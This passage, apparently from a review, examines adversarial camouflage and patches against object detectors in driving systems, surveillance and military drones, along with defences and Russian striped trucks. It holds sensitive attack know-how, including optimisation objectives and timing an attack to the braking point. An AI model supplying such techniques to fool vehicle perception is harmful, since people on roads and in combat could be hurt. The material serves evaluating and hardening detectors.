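Clustering can therefore make a lost track millions of times more likely without changing the miss rate. Di and colleagues published a single miss rate for each detector, covering all the daytime angles around the Peugeot, so we can't tell from their figures which row is most accurate.

Other tests suggest that missed detections cluster strongly by position. Lyu and colleagues placed their painted Audi at 24 combinations of direction and distance from a simulated vehicle, with 40 scenes for each. Average precision was 0.25 overall, compared with 0.62 for the plain car. In one direction, the painted car's score was 0.64 at 15 metres and 0.001 at 40. They didn't publish the plain car's score for each position, so any car may be hard to detect at some of them.

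Cao and colleagues filmed a pedestrian from a car moving at about 7 km/h. With a blank sheet of paper on the pedestrian's chest, YOLOv4-tiny detected the person with a confidence above 0.9. With the adversarial patch, it missed the person in more than 60 consecutive frames, over two seconds, from 4 metres away until contact. At that speed a car can stop in well under a metre, so it would have had room to stop if the detector had found the person at 4 metres.

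### A system-level test with stop signs

Wang, Luo and colleagues measured how detection errors affect a complete driving system. Their main test used stop signs, so its figures don't apply to vehicle wraps. A team with a wrapped car could use the same method.

The researchers tested three published attacks that cover a sign with a printed pattern: RP2 against YOLOv2, SIB against YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, and FTE against YOLOv3 and YOLOv5. None of the attacks had public code, so the team reproduced RP2 and FTE and used sign images from SIB's creators.

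The researchers printed full-size signs, placed them at the roadside and filmed them with a phone from the driving lane, from 45 metres away down to 4 metres. They divided this distance into nine stretches and calculated how often each detector found the sign in each one. Next they drove a virtual vehicle towards a stop sign in SVL, a driving simulator. They took the sign's true position from the simulator and randomly deleted it from frames to match the measured detection rates. The virtual vehicle used a standard tracker, Apollo's route planner and the speed controller from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The researchers did ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour and counted a violation whenever the vehicle crossed the stop line.

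No violations occurred in any of the attack runs. Yet the attacks' success rates against the detectors alone were 71.2% for RP2, 53.1% for SIB and 53.3% for FTE on YOLOv3, 41.0% for FTE on YOLOv5, and 5.2% for SIB on Faster R-CNN.

The detection rates by distance make this less surprising. The figures are the percentage of frames in which the detector found the sign.

| Distance (m) | YOLOv2, plain | YOLOv2, RP2 | YOLOv3, plain | YOLOv3, FTE | YOLOv5, plain | YOLOv5, FTE |
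|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 100 | 58 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 91 |
| 5–10 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10–15 | 71 | 76 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 15–20 | 31 | 35 | 100 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
| 20–25 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 43 | 99 | 88 |
| 25–30 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 1 | 89 | 48 |
| 30–35 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 52 | 4 |
| 35–40 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 40–45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The published success rate is the average share of missed frames over the nine stretches. YOLOv2 never detected the plain sign beyond 20 metres, but misses at those distances still counted as successes for RP2. By the same calculation, a plain sign would score 66% against YOLOv2, 44% against YOLOv3 and 26% against YOLOv5. RP2 scored 71% against YOLOv2, only about five points more than the plain sign.

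Wang and colleagues explain that the vehicle was always tracking the sign before it came within braking distance. At 30 miles per hour the vehicle needs about 15 metres to stop, and between 15 and 20 metres from the SIB sign, YOLOv3 still detected it in 90% of frames.

The simulation could hide violations because it deletes frames independently of one another within a stretch, as the toy tracker does. It reproduces the clustering of misses by distance, but not the runs of misses that a shadow or reflection might cause within five metres of road.

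### Redesigning the attack around the braking point

Wang and colleagues then made two changes to how the attacks compute their patterns, and called the result SysAdv. The first concerns the sizes at which the program practises. Earlier attacks sampled all sign sizes equally often. But a sign's width in pixels, $s$, is inversely proportional to its distance, and a vehicle at constant speed covers the same distance in every frame. The share of frames at each size is therefore

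$$p(s) \propto \frac{1}{s^2}$$

Four times as many frames show a sign at about 40 pixels wide as at about 80, so sampling these widths equally gives too much weight to close views.

The second change limits practice to distances between the farthest point at which the detector finds a plain sign and the braking point. In a simulated test of RP2, practising on sign sizes from 30 to 100 pixels gave an average success rate of 70.5%. Widening the range to 416 pixels lowered it to 51.9%. The wider range helped within 5 metres of the sign, where the vehicle could no longer stop, but nearly eliminated the attack's effect between 5 and 20 metres.

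The researchers printed and filmed the new signs in the same way. The table gives the percentage of ten runs that ended in a violation. It leaves out speeds at which the vehicle also ran the plain sign.

| Attack and detector | Speed (mph) | Original | New sizes only | New range only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
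| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 | 0 | 30 | 40 | 100 |

With both changes, the average violation rate rose from zero to about 70%. For FTE on YOLOv5, the share of frames missed between 20 and 25 metres, just before the braking point at 35 miles per hour, rose from 12% to 93%. At 25 miles per hour, the braking point is about 10 metres from the sign, where YOLOv5 still detected it easily. The 10% there required an extra smoothness term.

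The original attacks' violation rate of zero also depends on the vehicle's settings. When the researchers limited braking to 3.4 m/s², the original FTE attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in 20% of runs at 35 miles per hour with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with Autoware's. With that braking limit, the vehicle needs 36 metres to stop, and at that range YOLOv5 detected even the plain sign in only a quarter of frames. The study gives no violation rate for the plain sign at this setting, so some of the violations may have happened without the attack.

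The zero result also does not extend to other objects. An unmodified existing T-shirt pattern led to simulated collisions with a pedestrian in 47% of runs on average, and SysAdv raised this to 82%.

### Commercial cars that remember

Several of the same researchers later tested sign attacks on real cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack failed completely. The other two, both against stop-sign recognition in one car model, worked in all three attempts. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

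A likely cause is a longer memory than a tracker's. The team showed each car a sign for one second, hid it for a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still registered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed on every stretch of road long enough for the car to memorise it. If $f_j$ is the success rate on the $j$-th of $m$ stretches, the chance of success for the whole approach is roughly

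$$\prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j$$

An attack that always works on four stretches of road and works 10% of the time on a fifth has an average success rate of 82%, but only a 10% chance of hiding the sign on all five. The software's record of a moving car's position soon goes out of date, so it may lose track of a painted car in traffic more easily than a sign.

The researchers judged success by the dashboard display and drove at no more than 5 miles per hour, so the test didn't measure braking either. Results also vary between products. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against a commercial sign reader in real driving, and *PaniCar* (2025) lists other attacks, some using physical patches, that made real driver-assistance systems react wrongly.

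### Painted vehicles in driving systems

For painted vehicles, the closest thing to a system-level test came in May 2026 and doesn't try to hide the car at all. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, compute a pattern that makes the detector place the car's box slightly too far to one side. As the victim drives closer, its view of the pattern changes and the error grows, so the tracker concludes that the car is cutting in. The pattern is chosen to maximise

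$$\sum_{k=1}^{3} d_k \;-\; \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{2}\big(d_{k+1}-d_k-\bar{s}\big)^2$$

where $d_k$ is the sideways shift in frame $k$, $\bar{s}$ is the desired growth from one frame to the next, and $\lambda$ sets how strictly the program enforces it. A tracker can smooth over a box that vanishes for a frame, but it has no reason to reject one that moves like a real car.

Ju and colleagues rendered the patterns onto vehicles in nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. The average shifts were 0.12, 0.29 and 0.52 metres. The simulated victim braked hard, at 3 m/s² or more, in 55% of cases with one set of tracking and planning software and 62% with another. The highest rate was 87.5%, or seven of eight scenes with vans, but the program had computed the pattern on those same scenes.

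Some of this braking may have little to do with the illusion. When the researchers removed the term that pushes the box sideways, the final shift fell from 0.68 metres to 0.12 on one detector, but the victim still braked hard in 16% and 23% of cases. The main results don't include a random pattern for comparison. The attack also transferred poorly, shifting the box by at most 0.13 metres on a detector it wasn't computed against. Because the images came from recordings, the victim's braking couldn't change later camera images.

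The tests on the wrapped Audi provide physical evidence of missed detections but not of driving behaviour. Lyu and colleagues' pattern made four multi-camera models miss the car in 42% to 64% of the samples in which they had detected the plain car, compared with 29% to 43% for the older CNCA pattern. The researchers tested each sample separately, without a tracker or brakes, and counted a badly placed box as a miss. Kong and colleagues also measured a driving model's answers rather than a vehicle's movements.

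In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) did run closed-loop simulations. They studied a patch on the back of the car ahead that makes OpenPilot overestimate the distance to that car. They added an error directly to the software's distance estimate rather than showing it a patch. The error, based on earlier work, was 10 metres once the car ahead was within 80 metres and rose to 38 metres within 20.

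Emergency braking in the simulation depends on the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. If a vehicle travelling at 50 miles per hour is 20 metres behind one travelling at 30, the true time to collision is 2.2 seconds, which is short enough to trigger full braking. With 38 metres added to the distance estimate, the calculated time is 6.5 seconds, and the system doesn't brake at all.

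With no safety measures, all 120 simulated drives with the false distance ended in an accident, compared with 12 of 120 without an attack. Emergency braking prevented 19% of the accidents when it used the same false distance, and all of them when it had its own independent sensor. A simulated driver who took 2.5 seconds to react prevented 40%. Chen and colleagues measured what happens when an attack works continuously, which is hard for an attacker to achieve. Their results suggest that a second sensor matters more than the detector's exact miss rate, at least for a car straight ahead.

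Two other studies used patches. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a patch had a 100% "success rate" against four driving planners on one recorded drive, but the largest rise in collision rate was from 16.7% to 33.3%. The collision rates are all multiples of a twelfth, so that rise may be two extra collisions in 12 scenes. A random patch also scored 100% against one planner without changing its collision rate. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), researchers steered a physical test platform left and right by switching patterns on a phone screen, and the platform followed the whole sequence in both test settings. This is strong evidence that an attack can control a moving machine, but printed film can't switch patterns.

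None of these studies drove a complete automated vehicle towards a wrapped full-size car. A team could approximate this test by filming a car with the adversarial wrap and a car with a control wrap along a normal approach, then feeding the detector's output into driving software frame by frame. This would preserve the real sequences of consecutive missed frames, which Wang and colleagues' random deletions do not.

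### Surveillance and targeting

Surveillance and military systems may have only one or a few pictures of a vehicle. If software searches a single aerial photograph, a 17% miss rate means a vehicle has a 17% chance of escaping detection. A drone that follows a vehicle on video can again use a tracker to bridge missed frames.

A roadside camera may fall in between. If it checks ten frames of each passing car and records the car after a single detection, the car escapes only if it is missed in all ten. The chance of that is the same as for the toy tracker, between 2 in 100 million and 17%, depending on how the misses cluster. A passing car changes its angle to the camera quickly, so a long run of misses is less likely than when one vehicle follows another.

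Surveillance also has no equivalent of the braking point, after which detection is too late. If the camera stores its footage, the police can run a newer detector on it months later, so a wrap has to fool future software as well.

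## Hardening detectors and responding to new patterns

A wrap's pattern is fixed once it is on the car, but a camera's owner can change the software overnight. The owner can switch to a newer detector, train the current one on altered images, filter suspicious textures from images, or add views and sensors. Any of these defences may work against old patterns but fail against a new one. The strictest test is therefore an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and computes a new pattern to defeat it.

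### Switching to another detector

In *Exploring the Physical World Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built DCI (Discrete and Continuous Instant-level), a set of CARLA images for comparing detectors. Its main part covers 40 angles, 15 distances and more than 20,000 places. They applied three adversarial textures to a virtual Audi E-Tron: DAS, FCA and ASA, a later attack that also targets the network's attention. The figures are average precision in per cent.

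| Texture | YOLOv3 | YOLOv6 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 65.4 | 73.4 | 56.8 |
| ASA | 41.6 | 65.7 | 44.8 |
| DAS | 57.4 | 65.7 | 50.5 |
| FCA | 56.8 | 68.4 | 47.2 |
| Average drop | 13.4 | 6.8 | 9.3 |

Jiang and colleagues rank YOLOv6 as the most robust detector and YOLOv3 as the least, but YOLOv3's last place depends on including ASA. Without ASA, scores drop by an average of 8.3 points for YOLOv3, 6.3 for YOLOv6 and 8.0 for Faster R-CNN, but Faster R-CNN loses the largest share of its plain-car score. The textures were probably weak, because the program went through the training images only once. The comparison also doesn't include a random texture.

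The second part of DCI follows the car through seven scenes, such as a car park and a left turn. For one scene, a traffic circle, the published drops repeat the overall averages. In the other six, each detector has the smallest drop twice. Some of these figures must also be wrong, because they imply a score above 100%. In one scene, YOLOv6 and Faster R-CNN both score 100%, with drops of −7.01 and 2.86 points. If 100% is the plain car's score, YOLOv6 scored 107% on the painted car, and if it is the painted car's score, Faster R-CNN scored about 103% on the plain one. The scene results therefore can't support a ranking of the detectors.

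Later comparisons also favour newer detectors. YOLO11 missed the wrapped Peugeot less often than YOLOv5 did, and the large models DINO and GLIP kept most of their accuracy against R-PGA. But the patterns in those tests were computed against YOLOv3, so the newer detectors may have done well because the patterns weren't designed to fool them. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) computed clothing textures separately against Faster R-CNN, the one-stage FCOS and the transformer-based DN-DETR. AP50 for people wearing them was below 3% on all three, so a different design offers little protection once the attacker has a copy of the detector.

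### Training on altered images

Adversarial training adds altered images, with their correct labels, to the detector's training. It solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta \in B}\; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

For each image $x$ with correct answer $y$, the inner step searches a set $B$ of allowed changes for the change $\delta$ that most increases the detector's loss $L$. The outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ to keep the loss low even with that change.

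The obvious way to prepare for full-surface camouflage is to put large, strong patterns on the training objects. Li and colleagues found that this can make training collapse, perhaps because the pattern destroys too much of the object. Their method, PBCAT, combines a small strong change with a faint one over the whole image:

1. Place a square patch at random inside an object's box.
2. Divide it into 64 smaller squares and keep the half with the largest gradients.
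3. Change the pixels in those squares by up to 64 of the 255 brightness steps.
4. Change every pixel in the image by up to 4 steps.

In a square box, the strong change covers only 8% of the area. The program computes the gradients for the image and the weights in the same pass, so it needs about as much computation as ordinary training.

Li and colleagues tested full-surface textures on people, not vehicles, and computed a new attack against each defence. AdvTexture and AdvCaT are patterns that cover a person's clothes. The table gives AP50 in per cent for Faster R-CNN. The patch results come from photographs, and the rest come from rendered people.

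| Defence | Ordinary clothes | Patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Jedi (fills in unusually complex areas) | 88.1 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| FNC (limits strong internal signals) | 81.9 | 53.0 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Earlier training with faint changes only | 92.5 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 92.5 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Jedi and FNC helped against patches but barely helped against full-surface textures. Adversarial training with patches alone did no better, leaving AP50 below 2% for both textures. PBCAT reduced AP50 on ordinary photographs only slightly, from 96.2% to 95.4%, but how much it helped depended on the detector. With DN-DETR, AP50 was 57% against AdvCaT but only 17% against AdvTexture.

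Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are sufficient because physical attacks are usually weaker. That is a reasonable rule, but three patterns in the R-PGA study were exceptions, lowering AP50 by more points on the scale model than in CARLA. Li and colleagues also ran PBCAT on four videos of people in real adversarial clothes, and it detected the wearer in most frames.

PBCAT was trained on all 80 COCO classes, including cars and trucks, so a team could run it on existing photographs of a wrapped car. The nearest published evidence for vehicles is a test with small patches on objects of every class. PBCAT's average AP50 in that test was 37.8%, about 6 points above the earlier method's. *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2022) had already proposed using CARLA's changeable textures to produce painted cars for training. In its example, a detector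 labels a Tesla Model 3 as an orange. A detector trained this way would also need a road test, because it can learn to recognise CARLA's painted cars and still miss real ones.

### Finding suspicious textures

Another approach is to find the pattern and remove it before the detector runs. Most such defences were designed for patches, and how well they work depends heavily on the pattern's size. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, enlarged a patch to 1.5 times its usual width and recomputed it against FNC, which then gave no significant protection. They also printed a shirt and a pair of trousers with a pattern computed against several defended detectors together. The clothes succeeded in 96% of images against the undefended Faster R-CNN and in at least 64.8% against each of nine defended versions.

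Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, designed a filter, ASD, for full-surface textures as well. It measures contrast at several scales with a wavelet transform. At the finest scale, the program takes each block of four pixels, with brightnesses $a$ and $b$ above $c$ and $d$, and computes

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{(a+b-c-d)^2 + (a-b+c-d)^2 + (a-b-c+d)^2}$$

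A block on a plain door might have brightnesses of 0.50 and 0.52 in its left and right columns, which gives $F = 0.02$. A block with a dark stripe of 0.2 beside a light stripe of 0.8 gives $F = 0.6$. The program repeats the calculation on smaller and smaller versions of the image to find broader shapes. It then blurs every area where $F$ exceeds a threshold and passes the image to an adversarially trained detector.

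The filter and the trained detector compensate for each other's weaknesses. An attacker who knows about the filter can lower the pattern's contrast to stay under the threshold, but the trained detector copes better with weak patterns. Against attacks designed for this defence, AP50 was about 22 points higher than with earlier methods. These tests also used people rather than vehicles.

On a wrapped car, the filter might blur the whole body and leave the detector with the outline, windows and wheels. That could be enough, since the detector recognised the Peugeot by its uncovered parts in some photographs. Detection would probably suffer on vehicles with bold but innocent decoration, such as a delivery van covered in lettering. A tester should include such vehicles among the ordinary images, because plain cars alone would not reveal this problem.

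### Adding detectors, views and sensors

The simplest combination is to run two detectors and accept a box from either. On the Peugeot, YOLOv5 missed 17% of the wrapped cars and RT-DETR missed 2.5%. Together they would miss at most 2.5%, or about 0.4% if their misses were independent. But if each detector raises a false alarm on 2% of images, the pair raises one on up to 4%. An attacker can also prepare for a combination, as shown by the clothes that defeated nine defences and the car texture that Liu and colleagues computed against four detectors.

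A moving camera can also view an object again from another position. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, trained one network to combine successive views and another to choose the camera's next move, rewarding moves that reduce uncertainty about the scene. They report a 95% reduction in attack success across several tasks, no loss of ordinary accuracy, and good results against adaptive attacks. The method defends against patches, which often fail from a new angle. Full-surface camouflage is meant to work from every angle, so the gain would probably be smaller. Moving closer might still help, since the painted Audi was almost undetectable at 40 metres in one direction but fairly easy to detect at 15 metres.

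Coloured ink barely changes what radar, lidar and thermal cameras measure. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tested computed patterns on the hulls of uncrewed boats. When the attacker had the camera model's weights, the patterns hid 6 of 33 boats from a small YOLO detector and 8 of 35 from a large one. A boat hidden from the camera still produces a radar track, and a track with no matching camera detection can trigger an alarm. However, an ordinary boat that the camera misses because of glare triggers the same alarm.

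For cars, the best evidence is the simulated OpenPilot study, in which emergency braking with an independent sensor prevented every accident. The simulation assumed that the attack couldn't affect that sensor. An attacker who knows about a heat camera can add covers that hide engine heat, so a fair test of the camera has to include them.

### Striped trucks in Ukraine

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks with bold white markings began to appear on social media. In *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, a report for The War Zone, Newdick (2026) describes Ural and KAMAZ trucks painted with zebra stripes or leaf-like swirls. The paint covers most of the outside, including the wheels and tyres, which academic wraps leave bare. It resembles the "dazzle" paint used on British warships from 1917 to make their course and range hard to judge.

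The zebra stripes on Russian military trucks are apparently meant to confuse the software on Ukrainian drones that attack supply routes. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026), onboard software in the US-made Hornet can pick out targets for an operator to confirm or change. Brave1, Ukraine's government-backed defence technology platform, says a human authorises every strike. The stripes might therefore stop the software from suggesting a truck as a target, but an operator who looks at the picture will notice a striped truck more easily than a green one.

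Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, says in Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution". This means they no longer resemble the images used to train the classifier. He expects any one design to have "a brief shelf life" because developers can retrain on thousands of images of painted trucks. The army can then change the paint, and the cycle starts again. In *Zebra Trucks* (Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, June 2026), Chapple reports the same expert view of vivid patterns in general.

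This paint is striking, but nothing in the reports suggests that anyone computed the pattern to fool a detector, and that affects how long it will work. Stripes work because they are unfamiliar, so training on enough striped trucks should remove most of their effect. A computed pattern exploits a particular detector's weights and may keep working on a detector trained on plenty of odd paint. DAS, for instance, still weakened YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 in CARLA after retraining on simulator images had made them almost immune to random textures.

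None of the reports gives a measured effect for the stripes, such as a detection rate or strike rate. Newdick writes that their effectiveness remains to be seen, and one of the Russian bloggers quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) doubts that they will affect modern drones at all. Simulation gives no strong reason to expect much from unoptimised paint on a truck. In *TACO*'s simulated test of a military truck, random noise had little effect on YOLOv8, and ordinary camouflage made the truck easier to detect. But neither pattern was as bold as the stripes or covered the wheels.

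Painted patterns may matter less against heat cameras. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, told France 24 (republished by Modern Ghana) that stripes offer very little protection from a drone that relies mainly on thermal imaging. Nick Reynolds, a land-warfare specialist quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), says the stripes' effectiveness also depends on whether the army combines the paint with thermal camouflage.

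### How quickly defenders can catch up

Retraining may need far fewer real photographs than the thousands Humphreys used. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) started with 24 training photographs of each of 15 types of military vehicle, all without added camouflage. They used image generators to add foliage, netting or multispectral covers, which are meant to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. They trained a detector on both the real and edited pictures, then tested it on 303 real photographs of camouflaged vehicles.

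Mean average precision rose by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting. Plain black bars over the vehicles helped less, so realistic detail contributed to the gain. For multispectral covers, the largest gain was 4.4 points, after the team adjusted the generator using 14 real examples. Image generators are trained on many pictures of branches but few of these covers. Stripes should be easy to add, because the training data also includes many pictures of zebras.

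If drones brought back 20 usable photographs of striped trucks a day, collecting 2,000 would take 100 days, while collecting 14 would take less than a day. A text prompt for stripes needs no photographs. Nobody has published how quickly Ukrainian developers respond. The test by Stein and colleagues also differs from a drone's task, because its photographs are mostly close-ups taken from the ground, and the hard part was identifying the type of vehicle rather than finding it.

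Newdick says a drone could learn to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Marijan warns that training too aggressively on one pattern could make the software flag a logo on a civilian vehicle. Suppose a retrained detector flags 95% of striped trucks and 0.5% of other objects, and a drone passes 2,000 other objects for every striped truck. It then raises about ten false alarms for each truck it finds. Retraining on striped trucks together with plain trucks and striped objects that aren't trucks should reduce this risk, by teaching the detector that stripes are just one way a truck can look.

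The attacker's next move may also take little effort. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, suggested in 2024 that new patterns could keep programmers busy for very little gain. If attackers have a copy of the retrained detector, they can also compute a pattern against it. Lyu and colleagues computed theirs in about 20 hours on one graphics processor, which is probably less time than it takes to repaint a fleet.

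A test of a retrained detector should include designs left out of its training. A team could train on stripes and test on swirls, then compute a new pattern against the retrained detector and test that too. If the detector finds striped trucks but misses swirled ones, it has learned to handle only the stripes, and a new pattern will probably fool it. The test should also include plain trucks and civilian vehicles, scored at the same threshold, to show whether retraining made the detector miss more plain trucks or raise more false alarms on civilian vehicles.
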